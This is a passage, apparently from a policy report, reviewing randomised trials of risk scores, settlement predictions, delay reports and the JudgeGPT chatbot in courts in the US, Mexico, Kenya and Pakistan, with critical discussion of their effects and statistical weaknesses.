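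From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial in which judges received the PSA in about half of the cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court staff numbered cases in order of arrival, which made the allocation effectively random. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest.

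*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, using interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see PSA | Judge saw PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA release, judge release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| PSA bail, judge bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA bail, judge release | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA release, judge bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
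| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges who had not seen the PSA's recommendation still agreed with it in 70% of cases, so the high agreement rate among judges who saw it doesn't mean that they were deferring to it. The measurable effect of seeing the recommendation was a 5.6-percentage-point increase in agreement, equal to less than a fifth of the cases in which judges would otherwise have departed from it. Judges who saw it still departed from it in about one case in four.

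Judges required cash bail in about 25% of cases in both groups, so the PSA had more effect on which people had to pay than on how many.

### Whether the bail decisions improved

A judge can err on bail by releasing someone who then commits a crime or by demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Researchers can observe only the first error, because nobody knows how someone required to post bail would have behaved after an unconditional release.

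Randomisation provides a way around this problem. With enough cases, both groups should contain the same share of people who would offend if released without bail. If fewer of them go free in one group, more of them must have received bail there. This gives a formula for the difference between the groups:

*change in error rate = 2 × change in share released who then offend + change in share given bail*

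Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and judges require bail from 250 in both. Of those released, 180 commit a crime without the PSA and 170 with it, so judges using the PSA make ten fewer harmful releases. Since they require bail from the same number of people, they must also make ten fewer unnecessary bail decisions, for a total of 20 fewer errors.

In the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes when judges saw the PSA. Always following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges' own decisions. So would following the decisions of Llama 3, an older open LLM given the same inputs. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that even the best simple rule for when to show judges the PSA would reduce the error rate for new crimes by only about one percentage point.

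The final report on the trial, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. In PSA cases, 28% of people were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other cases, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either. Judges did respond to the scores, however. Among people with a crime-risk score of 5, 45% were released without bail when the judge saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge did not.

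Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. People with high PSA scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores, so the predictions contained little useful information. Bail may also have made little difference. They estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5% of the people arrested, so even a perfect predictor could not have improved the results much.

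A permanent system may also have a different effect from the one the trial measured. Judges who see a score in only half of their cases may treat it as unusual, or learn how cases tend to be scored and apply that pattern to cases without a score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how changes in judges' responsiveness would alter the estimated effect.

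### Utah judges who saw only the file

Automation bias should be more likely when a judge has little other information. In Utah, judges make the first bail decision from an electronic file, without a hearing or arguments from either side. The file contains the charges and a police officer's account of the arrest, usually a paragraph or two long, and the judge can also search criminal records.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Judges there were much stricter than the PSA. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the PSA, they set cash bail when it would have recommended release. When judges saw the PSA, this fell to 46.1%. Overall agreement rose from about 42% to 48%, almost the same increase as in Dane County. Utah judges still disagreed with the PSA in more than half of all cases, even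 though they had little information about each case and received an explicit recommendation.

The share of people released without bail rose from about 18% to 24%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm unnecessary bail does. Imai and colleagues found that the more weight they gave that harm, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better. When they gave it less weight, the comparison was often inconclusive.

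The researchers also propose a different type of score, called a "triage score", for choosing between bail and release. A conventional risk score does not estimate whether bail would change a person's behaviour. For example, two people may be equally likely to miss court, one because they forget dates and the other because they plan to leave the state, but a deposit might deter only one of them. Despite its name, the triage score does not concern the order in which a court hears cases.

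### Judges who override the advice

Judges who often disagree with a score are not simply copying it, but they may be replacing good advice with worse decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews a study of 62 bail judges. Some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, and these judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Judges whose overrides made outcomes worse were more likely to jail people who lived in another state, although an out-of-state address was a poor predictor of misconduct.

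In Virginia, judges sentencing people for drug offences, fraud and larceny receive a risk score that can recommend an alternative to prison, such as probation. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports on a study of more than 50,000 convictions, in which use of the scores was associated with markedly less jail time but also with apparent discrimination against Black offenders. Judges did not receive the scores at random, so other differences between the cases may explain part of both results. Another Virginia study, reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences when judges departed from the recommendations, so judges' biases can still affect sentences when judges have the final say.

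Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing, and they find no sign in the research so far that judges rely on the scores too much. In one of the Virginia studies, the influence of the recommendations decreased over time, though critics would expect it to grow. But almost all of this research comes from the United States and covers only a few tools.

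### Rules that judges already follow

If judges' decisions already follow simple rules, having software make some of those decisions would change less than critics fear. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. For each magistrate, they searched for short decision trees, chains of yes-or-no questions such as whether the defendant has a pending case or is under a certain age.

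Between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions did not fit any of the good trees. After excluding these, the researchers found that a single short tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. This result is less impressive than it sounds because magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases, so a program that always answered "refuse" would have matched most decisions.

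Individual magistrates treated similar cases alike 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A shared recommendation could reduce these differences, though the small effects in Dane County and Utah suggest that judges would often ignore it.

Manchanda and colleagues read the records for a sample of the decisions that fitted no rule. In every one, they found a data error, charges in another county, or a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned but the database did not contain. A fully automated system working from the database would have decided all of these cases with wrong or incomplete information.

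### How common automation bias is

Studies outside the courtroom also find some automation bias, but people do not always defer to the machine. In one laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. That figure includes changes for the better, so it overstates how often the advice caused an error.

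Evidence from medicine bears on the claim that busy judges are the most likely to defer to software. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested people who assessed tissue samples with AI advice and found automation bias at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it made performance fall further when the bias occurred. If judges behave similarly, a heavier caseload might not make automation bias more common but could make its effects more serious. The result may not carry over to courts, because reading arguments is different work from examining images.

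The findings on risk scores may also understate the risk from software that drafts rulings, because rejecting a draft takes more work than rejecting a score. To learn how judges use such software, researchers have to give it to them, which some studies with judges do not do. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, for example, compared the sentences proposed by LLMs and by 123 retired judges in two fictional criminal cases. The LLMs were more consistent, but the study did not test whether their advice would have changed a judge's sentence. The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan did give working judges an LLM assistant.

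*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people rated decisions on bail, sentencing and arbitration. They considered decisions by an algorithm alone less fair than decisions by a human. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even with minimal scrutiny, the difference disappeared overall, though in some groups it only shrank. A court could therefore keep the public's confidence even if its judges' review caught almost none of the software's errors.

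One safeguard is to have the judge decide before seeing the machine's answer and to send disagreements to a second judge. This keeps the first decision independent. In Dane County, judges working alone disagreed with the PSA in 30% of cases, all of which would have needed a second judge. In a court with a backlog, this safeguard would improve decisions but make cases wait longer.

### Why faster reviews may not shorten the queue

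Researchers can measure some things better in a simulation than in a working court. They can prepare an answer key, give the same file to people with and without advice, and time every step. They can also plant errors in the advice to see who catches them. But the files come from closed cases, so nobody is waiting for the result, and the participants have no other work to spend the saved time on. Lawyers and litigants also can't react by filing more cases.

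The bail trials took place in working courts, but they mainly measured missed court dates, new crimes and time in jail. They were not designed to test whether the Public Safety Assessment saved time, and the assessment gave the judge one more document to read.

A large percentage saving on one task can amount to little staff time. In Los Angeles, 30,000 requests at four minutes each take 2,000 hours of staff time a year. If the Default Assistant reduced that by 25.9%, the court would save about 518 hours, less than a third of one full-time job.

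Better checking could use up even that saving. In the audit, 32% of the cases contained errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct. If the court caught all of these errors and each plaintiff filed again, staff would have 9,600 more requests to review, for a total of 39,600. At the faster pace, those reviews would take about 1,956 hours, almost as long as the court spends now. However, fewer people would lose wages over debts that the plaintiff had not properly proved.

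## Field experiments that gave parties and courts information

Two large randomised trials in working courts tried to shorten delays without recommending a decision to the judge. In Mexico City, researchers showed workers and employers a prediction of how their own case would end, hoping more would settle. In Kenya, the judiciary sent courts a one-page report on their own delays, with no predictions about individual cases. Both trials then followed real cases.

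### What the parties in Mexico City saw

Most cases in the Mexico City Labor Court come from dismissed workers claiming severance pay. Sadka and colleagues built a "calculator" from the court's closed cases. They used 2,158 cases from one subcourt (a section that handles particular industries) for their first experiment and 5,005 cases from five subcourts for two later ones.

The models used only information available when a worker files a claim, such as wage, length of service, weekly hours, industry, the items claimed and whether the lawyer is private or public. The calculator can therefore forecast outcomes, unlike most software that researchers test on finished judgments. Sadka and colleagues fitted several types of model to 70% of the closed cases and kept whichever best matched the results in the other 30%.

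A member of the research team gave the parties a single printed sheet and spent about five minutes explaining it. One sample sheet was for a worker who had earned 350 pesos a day. It gave a 65.1% chance of a settlement, worth 26,052 pesos on average, and a 3.4% chance of a ruling that led to a payment, worth 50,925 pesos. In the remaining 31.5% of similar cases, the worker got nothing. The expected payment was therefore:

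*0.651 × 26,052 + 0.034 × 50,925 ≈ 18,700 pesos, or about $935*

The sheet also listed the legal minimum this worker was owed if the dismissal was unfair, 44,110 pesos. The worker could see that similar claims had brought in about 42% of that amount.

For the experiment at first hearings, the researchers shortened the sheet and made a separate version for each side. Both versions gave the expected settlement. The worker's version added the share of workers who collect nothing after a ruling, and the employer's version added the average amount that winning workers collect. The figures came from real cases, but each side saw the risk most likely to make it settle, so the choice of figures also encouraged settlement.

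### Three trials with real disputes

The researchers tested the calculator at three stages of a dispute and compared people who received a prediction with people who didn't.

| Trial | Participants | Unit randomised | Settled without prediction | Settled with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing cases, March–May 2016 | 636 cases at any stage, in one subcourt | Case | 6% on the day | 11% on the day |
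| First hearings, October 2016–February 2017 | 1,096 cases in five subcourts | Day | 16% on the day | 20% on the day |
| Before filing, May 2017–August 2018 | 1,929 dismissed workers who had not yet hired a lawyer | Day | 39% within two months | 45% within two months |

In the version published in 2024, Sadka and colleagues say that the predictions nearly doubled settlement rates, which is true of the ongoing cases. An earlier draft gave that increase as 75%, although its figures imply about 83%. The increase at first hearings was smaller relative to the starting rate and could be due to chance.

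The prediction had little or no effect when only the lawyers came to the hearing. When the worker was also there, it raised same-day settlement from 19% to about 35% in ongoing cases and from 27% to about 42% at first hearings. Workers attended only 18% of hearings, so this stronger result is based on roughly 300 cases.

The result barely changed when the researchers accounted for the possibility that the workers who attend are the ones who are ready to settle. To do this, they relied on the court's random assignment of hearing times, because workers are more likely to come to the earliest and latest slots.

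### Whether the extra settlements lasted

A prediction that only speeds up a settlement saves the court some hearings, but one that leads to a new settlement can also save it a trial. In *Bargaining through Agents* (2025), a podcast from the Oxford research centre CSAE, Seira said the effect stayed constant over four years, so the predictions must have caused settlements that would not otherwise have happened.

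The long-run figures are less conclusive. By 2020, 47.8% of cases with a prediction had settled, compared with 41.3% of the others. But this comparison pools first-hearing cases, 70% of which received a prediction, with ongoing cases, half of which did. Newer cases are more likely to settle anyway, so the difference probably exaggerates the calculator's effect.

In another comparison, which allowed for differences between subcourts, Sadka and colleagues estimated that the prediction raised long-run settlement by about 9 percentage points when the worker had attended and lowered it by about 2 points when the worker had not. Chance could explain either figure. Because so few workers attended, the average effect across all cases is roughly zero. The evidence for a lasting effect is stronger among workers who attended with a private lawyer, for whom the estimated increase was about 15 points.

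For those workers, the prediction also shortened cases by almost four months on average. It had no measurable effect on the length of cases that did not settle, so the time saved came from settlement.

### Overconfident clients and their lawyers

In the ongoing cases, both sides expected to win. Workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average and employers' lawyers put theirs at 68%, while the calculator estimated the workers' chance at 41%. Only 27% of workers knew that the basic entitlement was 90 days' pay, and depending on the item, 20% to 50% were wrong about whether their lawsuit included it.

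The prediction reduced workers' optimism only slightly. Workers who had not yet filed a claim put their chance of winning at 89%, and seeing the sheet lowered that estimate by six percentage points. A small average change could still matter if it affected workers who were already close to accepting an offer.

The prediction had no effect when the worker was absent, which suggests that lawyers did not pass it on. Private lawyers typically charge about $100 to file a case and take 30% of what the worker recovers. The filing fee gives them a reason to accept weak cases and encourage high hopes. Private lawyers ask for 86% more than public lawyers in comparable cases but recover no more. After fees, around 40% of their clients lose money.

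Private lawyers can also wait longer for a payout than their clients can. Lawyers in the trial typically had more than 30 cases at once, so losing one hardly mattered to them, while a worker who had just lost a job had only one case and needed money soon. A lawyer might therefore prefer to hold out for a large award when the client would be better off settling. The prediction had no measurable effect on workers with public lawyers, but there were only 132 such cases, too few to rule out an effect.

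### The prediction or the conversation

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the prediction. According to J-PAL's *Impact of Customized Information and Mediation on Labor Court Settlement Rates*, the trial with ongoing cases included another group that received no prediction. Staff instead asked its members to meet with a conciliator, a court employee who helps parties reach agreement. Same-day settlement rose by about five percentage points, as it did with the calculator, and again only when the worker was present.

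Parties who received the calculator's sheet could also postpone their hearing for a few minutes to negotiate with a conciliator. The sheet may have worked partly by prompting a conversation that the court could have prompted without software. But settlements did not increase when the researchers only handed out a leaflet advertising the free conciliation service.

The best argument for the calculator is that it can prompt parties to talk at very little cost. A court with too few conciliators could print predictions for everyone and reserve the conciliators for parties who want to negotiate. To find out whether the prediction adds anything to conciliation, researchers would need to send every pair of parties to a conciliator and give only some pairs the prediction.

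### What workers received

Extra settlements help the court, but they could leave workers worse off. Sadka and colleagues compared what workers received after subtracting private lawyers' fees and discounting later payments. Among workers who attended, those with a prediction were better off by about 100 to 360 pesos on average ($5 to $18), depending on assumptions about unresolved cases, but this difference is too small to distinguish from no change.

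Analysis using a second method, which gives more weight to differences between small payments, showed a significant gain. The two results are compatible because workers given a prediction were less likely to end up with nothing, but also less likely to receive a very large award. A modest settlement helps a worker who would have lost the case but may leave one who would have won a large award worse off.

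Both methods probably understate the benefit, because they count court awards in full even when employers don't pay them. In 17 cases where workers won and collected something, they got 52% of the award on average. In another 50 cases, workers had won but not yet collected anything.

The results from workers who had not yet filed are easier to interpret because all of them took part in person. Two months later, those who had seen a prediction were seven percentage points less likely to report that they had recently been unable to pay for rent, water or electricity, and about seven points less likely to have lacked money for food. The survey came too early to show whether some workers had given up larger payments later.

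### The judge's role and the risk to weaker parties

Giving judgment predictions to the parties avoids most of the objections to giving them to judges. Either party can ignore the prediction and go on with the case. If they settle, there is no ruling for software to influence. Otherwise, the judge decides on the written record as before, with fewer other cases waiting.

The parties bear the risk, because nobody has to decide whether the settlement gives the worker what the law requires. In the court's past cases, workers collected about half the legal minimum on average. Some could not prove wages that employers had paid in cash, and others won but could not collect. A calculator trained on these cases learns from payments that such obstacles reduced, so it predicts low payments for the next worker too.

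Sadka and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that people need to know how the court works. They compare it to telling parents what an education at the local school is worth, which helps them choose without improving the school. The argument is convincing for one worker deciding whether to accept an offer, but weaker if a court gives out predictions permanently. Employers could then cite the low figures in every negotiation, and the resulting settlements would become training data for the next version of the calculator.

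Among cases in the trial that settled, 29% of those with a prediction ended within 25% of the predicted figure, compared with 24% of those without one. This suggests that predictions moved settlements slightly towards the predicted amount, though the effect could grow if lawyers and conciliators came to treat that figure as the normal settlement amount.

The calculator may also have underestimated how often cases reach a ruling, because it drew only on closed cases. About 30% of the cases filed in 2011 were still open when the researchers collected their data, and many of those would probably end in a ruling. The sample sheet put the chance of a ruling at about 6%, whereas the researchers estimate that around 25% of the court's cases end in one. They warned parties that the predictions came only from closed cases.

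The danger is greater where one party has power over the other. Chen and Ramos-Maqueda, writing for the World Bank's research group DIME, describe free mediation centres in Peru that handle child support and custody, where the stronger party may be able to pressure the weaker one into accepting an offer. A prediction based on such agreements could make an unfair offer look normal. Showing the legal entitlement beside the prediction, as the Mexican sheet did, gives the weaker party a basis for challenging the offer.

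### From the trial to Mexico's labour law

Sadka presented early results to the group that drafted Mexico's 2019 labour reform, according to CSAE. The law requires workers and employers to attempt conciliation before a lawsuit, and because of the trial's findings, workers have to attend in person. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the last phase took effect in October 2022, and conciliation may last up to 45 days. The reform also created new labour courts, while the old Mexico City court still had to finish more than 120,000 open files.

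The law adopted the meetings more fully than the calculator. J-PAL's *Scaling Up Information to Expedite Conciliation* describes a later project that aims to show typical settlement ranges during these meetings.

If the effect seen before filing applied to everyone who would otherwise have sued, the old court would have received about 3,600 fewer cases a year, not quite enough to stop its backlog from growing. Sadka and colleagues add that faster payment could encourage more dismissed workers to make claims.

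### Kenya's one-page reports

The Kenyan trial aimed to reduce adjournments. Between 2015 and early 2019, 22% of hearings in the country's High Courts ended in an adjournment, and the next date was typically three months away. The court itself caused about 27% of adjournments, for example when the judge was absent.

*Making Information Actionable* (Chemin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges would adjourn less often if their superiors could see the figures. The trial covered 123 court stations, each of which can include a High Court and a lower magistrates' court. The researchers randomly divided the stations into three groups of 41. In the first group, judges received a report on their court. In the second, the report also went to a local committee of lawyers, police, prosecutors and community representatives. The third group received no reports.

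Each one-page report listed cases filed and resolved, the clearance rate and the three most common reasons for adjournments. In February 2019, for example, the magistrates' court in Baricho received 41 civil cases and resolved 15. It adjourned civil cases 29 times, 16 of them because the court was not sitting. According to the report, fixing that problem would raise the clearance rate by 27%. That estimate came from a correlation in past data, in which a one-point fall in the share of civil cases adjourned was associated with a five-point rise in the clearance rate.

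The reports came with instructions from the Chief Justice to act on them, and clearance rates affect judges' promotions and transfers, so the trial tested information backed by a superior's authority.

A single report in 2019 had no significant effect, while four quarterly reports between August 2021 and August 2022 had a significant effect only in the High Courts.

| High Courts | Comparison courts | Estimated change after four reports |
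|---|---|---|
| Court appearances ending in adjournment | 6.3% | −4.3 percentage points |
| Hearings ending in adjournment | 18% | −7.0 percentage points |
| Days from filing to resolution | 993 | −107 |
| Cases filed per court per day | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Cases resolved per court per day | 2.2 | +0.5 |

Most of the improvement came from a drop in adjournments caused by the court itself. Sending the report to the local committee as well made almost no difference, which suggests that judges were responding to their superiors. The magistrates' courts, where adjournments did not fall, account for about 86% of recorded appearances. Chemin and colleagues point out that High Court cases take nearly three times as long, which leaves more delay to remove.

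The 107-day reduction is about 11%; an earlier draft, *Data Science for Justice* (2022), reported 22%. Fewer adjournments can't easily explain even the smaller reduction. Cases average four hearings, so lowering the chance of adjournment by seven percentage points at each would save about 25 days. To explain the rest, the researchers suggest that one adjournment can lead to others and that judges may have worked harder overall. The estimate relies on cases filed in late 2021 that courts had resolved by March 2023, although the average case takes 2.7 years. A method that allows for unfinished cases gave a similar result.

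Judges under pressure to improve their figures might decide carelessly or dismiss cases too soon. Chemin and colleagues found no significant increase in appeals or in dismissals and similar closures. The appeals test is weak, however, because the comparison courts' records contained almost no appeals.

### A benchmark for court software

Kenya's reports are a useful benchmark because they are cheap and can't replace a judge's view of a case. They use records that the judiciary already collects and contain nothing about who should win. A court considering an AI assistant could compare it with a similar one-page report, as well as with doing nothing. If the assistant doesn't reduce delay by more than the report does, its extra cost and the risk that judges will rely on it too much are hard to justify.

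The same approach has worked elsewhere. DIME reports that sending Senegal's Chief Justice a similar diagnosis of delays reduced adjournments by 40%. In a randomised trial in Chile, court managers became more productive after receiving comparisons with their peers. Chen and Ramos-Maqueda prefer this kind of feedback to recommending decisions, which judges may reject or follow selectively. Both helped to run the Kenyan trial, so they are not neutral, but the weak effects of risk scores on bail decisions fit their view.

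Reports like these are a limited benchmark because they require reliable digital records and judicial leaders who will act on them. They help most where judges can easily prevent the delay, for example by turning up or giving notice of an absence. They would do much less for a court whose judges already sit every day but can't keep up with writing judgments. A drafting tool might help there.

Faster High Courts in Kenya also attracted more cases, mainly commercial and civil ones. By imprecise estimates, each court received one more case a day but resolved only half a case more. The clearance rate did not change significantly. People whose cases the courts resolved waited less, but the trial does not show that the backlog shrank.

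## Field trials with judges and clerks in Pakistan and Brazil

Two more recent trials gave court staff AI tools for their daily work, whereas the trials in Mexico City and Kenya gave people information about a case or a court. In Pakistan, judges received JudgeGPT, a chatbot for legal research and drafting. In Fortaleza, Brazil, clerks received software that groups similar rulings for them to process together. Output rose in both trials, but neither showed that a backlog shrank.

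### How JudgeGPT answers a question

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which are now far behind the best. Some Pakistani judges were already using commercial chatbots, but these often made up case law, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). Mehmood and colleagues therefore connected the model to a collection of 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes.

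Software first divides every document into passages of several hundred words. When a judge asks a question, JudgeGPT picks search terms, retrieves the ten passages that match them best, and writes an answer from these passages and its general knowledge. Footnotes link to the passages so the judge can read them. The model has hidden instructions to cite only cases from the collection.

The search matches keywords, so it can miss a judgment that discusses the same point in different terms. The collection also has no judgments from after 2024. As with the Default Assistant in Los Angeles, an answer can be wrong even when its citation is genuine.

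### Who received the tool, and how much they used it

The trial covered 1,559 judges from 118 districts, all of them volunteers.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work | 487 in March 2024, 492 in September 2024, 218 in February 2025 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | February 2025 |
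| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | February 2025 |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments and a final project. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to check the chatbot's answers against the sources. The lecturers warned them against asking broad legal questions, which chatbots are more likely to get wrong.

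Judges with targeted training sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, which had no access, while those with generic training sent only about 25 more. Part of this gap arose because many of the judges with targeted training had the tool for longer. Even when compared at the same point, 40 weeks after receiving access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts on average and those with generic training fewer than 50. The targeted training therefore seems to have greatly increased use of the tool.

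The groups also contained different kinds of judges. Mehmood and colleagues explain in their design document that they drew lots twice, first among 979 judges who signed up by February 2024 and then among 580 who signed up later. The generic and control groups came entirely from the later volunteers, who had rated their own research skills lower and used online legal resources less than the earlier ones.

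Comparing only the later volunteers with each other avoids this problem. Among them, judges with targeted training were about 8 percentage points more likely than the control group to report using AI frequently, a difference that could be due to chance. The judges who started in March 2024 were 21 points more likely than the same control group to report frequent use.

The number of people logging in to JudgeGPT each month peaked at 692 in March 2025 and had fallen to 234 by May 2026, out of 1,531 account holders. Some judges may have lost interest and others may have switched to newer chatbots, but the platform's records can't show which.

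### The effect on cases resolved

Pakistan's judicial yearbooks report the number of cases resolved by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues couldn't compare the output of judges who had the tool with that of judges who didn't. Instead, they used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in the number of cases resolved in districts where many judges had the tool with the change in districts where few did.

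For each district, they divided the number of judges who received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024 by the number of sitting judges in 2023. They then related this share to the number of cases resolved from 2021 to 2024. Leaving out some adjustments for staffing, their model is:

*cases resolved = district's usual level + national change that year + 9,239 × share of judges treated (in 2024 only)*

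The average district resolved 29,201 cases a year. The last row of the table extends the estimate well beyond the typical district.

| Share of judges treated | Extra cases resolved per year | Increase over the average |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (25th percentile of districts) | 616 | 2.1% |
| 20% (median district) | 1,848 | 6.3% |
| 100% | 9,239 | 31.6% |

This comparison can't separate the chatbot's effect from the course's. The generic and control groups didn't start their own course until February 2025, after the last year of court data. In 2024, the early group had a new tool, nine hours of lectures and the attention of the national judicial academy, while most of their colleagues had none of these. In Kenya, one-page reports sped up some courts solely through attention from superiors.

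### Whether the increase is plausible

If the whole gain came from the treated judges, each of them resolved about 32% more cases. By the earlier formula for a judge's week, JudgeGPT would have had to save a judge who works 48 hours 11.5 hours, or about 71% of the time judges spend on legal research and writing. Yet judges with JudgeGPT reported spending as much time on legal research as the control group did. Mehmood and colleagues cite this as evidence that judges did not simply work longer hours, but it also gives no sign that the tool saved them time.

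The amount of use also seems too small to explain the estimated effect. From March to August 2024, when the first group had the tool almost to itself, the average account sent about 27 prompts a month, spread over ten conversations. Some of these were probably homework for the course. The estimate implies that each treated judge resolved about 38 extra cases a month, or more than one for every prompt. A judge might reuse one template in dozens of similar cases, but it seems unlikely that this happened often enough to produce such an average.

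Judges outside the first group may have contributed to the gain. The 492 judges in the second group received JudgeGPT in September 2024, but the calculation leaves them out of the treated share. If every district had equal numbers of first-group and second-group judges, the gain per judge while using the tool would be about 27%, which is still very high. Colleagues without accounts may also have picked up useful templates or habits.

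The reported 6.3% increase in resolved cases may also be too high. The earlier calculation gave a 9% gain for a judge whose tool saves a quarter of research and writing time. If a fifth of a district's judges had the tool and each achieved that gain, the district would resolve less than 2% more cases.

### Other explanations for the increase

A lottery decided which volunteers received JudgeGPT first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each, and ten volunteer in the first district and two in the second. On average, five judges in the first district and one in the second would receive early access. The first district may also have a more energetic chief judge or better computers, which could help it resolve more cases even without JudgeGPT.

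Mehmood and colleagues found that districts with many and few treated judges had similar caseloads and staffing before the trial, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out differences in motivation or management. A stronger test would compare districts where the same share of judges volunteered, so that only luck determined how many judges had the tool in 2024. The main estimates account for the number of sitting judges and vacancies, but not the number of volunteers.

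One year of results is also hard to interpret because national output changed so much from year to year. Pakistan's district courts resolved 1.8 million cases in 2022, 3.3 million in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024. If the estimate is right, the 487 judges in the first group each resolved 462 extra cases a year, which would account for only about 225,000 of the 1.65 million increase in 2024.

Most of that national jump came from criminal cases, which rose by 82%, while civil cases rose by 15%. An alternative analysis in the study also attributes most of JudgeGPT's effect to criminal cases. This suggests the estimate may include part of a surge that had other causes. The model removes any change that adds the same number of cases in every district, but a national surge would add far more cases in a city like Lahore than in a small rural district.

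The alternative analysis uses the number of treated judges instead of their share. It implies that doubling this number in a district, typically from about five to ten, would raise output by about 15,000 cases a year, or about 3,000 for each additional treated judge. That is twice as many as an average judge resolves in total. A research assistant can't plausibly have that effect, so districts with many treated judges probably resolved more cases for other reasons too.

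The data also appear to contain an error. The study's summary statistics list an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48 for the share of treated judges, which can't exceed 1. The mistake is harmless if it affects only that table, but if the main analysis used the same numbers, a few districts with wrong judge counts could have determined the result.

The analysis may have used the uncorrected shares, because its main estimate seems too precise. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is only about 600 cases. A rough calculation gives several thousand for 118 districts whose shares typically differ by about 0.2, as the study's text describes. Repeating the analysis with corrected shares would show which shares it used.

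The researchers' conclusion has some support, because districts with more treated judges were not already improving faster before 2024, and the estimate remained positive when the researchers left out one region at a time. JudgeGPT may well have helped judges resolve more cases, but the 6.3% figure is much less certain than one would expect from a randomised trial with 1,559 judges.

### Resolved cases and pending cases

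Mehmood and colleagues listed the case backlog as one of the outcomes they hoped to measure when they registered the trial. Their 2026 paper reports the effect on resolved cases but not on pending ones, even though its data include the number pending in each district. The study therefore doesn't support The Decoder's headline, *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

To find out whether JudgeGPT reduced the backlog, the researchers could compare changes in pending cases between districts, using data they already have.

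### Whether decisions got worse

Mehmood and colleagues first looked at appeals that other judges in the same district courts decide. Courts received about 19 such appeals for every 1,000 resolved cases. In a district with the median share of treated judges, the estimated appeal rate fell by less than 1%, so the additional decisions did not lead to noticeably more appeals.

Appeals are a weak measure of the quality of decisions, and someone whose case ended in December 2024 might not have appealed before the data stopped. The share of decisions that higher courts overturned would be more useful, but Mehmood and colleagues expect that information to take several years.

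The researchers also examined judgments from before and after the training. They had planned for the judicial academy to collect random samples, but judges instead submitted judgments as part of the course and may have chosen their better work. The main comparison of quality covers only 259 of the 1,559 judges.

GPT-5-mini, an LLM, compared earlier and later judgments by the same judge. It rated the later ones higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of 90 pairs and agreed with the LLM about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. However, a stricter statistical test suggests the improvement could be due to chance. An LLM may also give higher ratings to text that another LLM has polished.

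The length and readability of judgments barely changed. Judges with targeted training cited about three fewer statutes and precedents per judgment than the control group, which averaged about seven, but this estimate is very imprecise. The researchers found no significant change in language that favoured men or Muslims.

None of these checks found clear harm, but they would miss a well-written judgment that reached the wrong result, because nobody compared the decisions with the evidence in the case files.

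### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

The chat records are the trial's best evidence on whether judges let software decide. Mehmood and colleagues used an LLM to classify the judges' prompts by what the judges wanted.

| What the judge wanted | Approximate share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the law | Nearly 60% | Whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a family case |
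| Help with a task the judge had already decided on | 20% | Simplifying a finished judgment for the parties |
| The substance of a decision, such as its outcome or reasoning | 20% | Whether a man accused of smuggling should get bail |

In another example of the last kind, a judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business and asked the chatbot how the case should end. Pakistan's Supreme Court has ruled that AI is only an assistant and cannot replace a judge's decision, according to 24NewsHD's *Artificial intelligence can’t substitute judge’s decision-making*. A judge who simply adopted the chatbot's answer would be letting it replace the judge's own decision.

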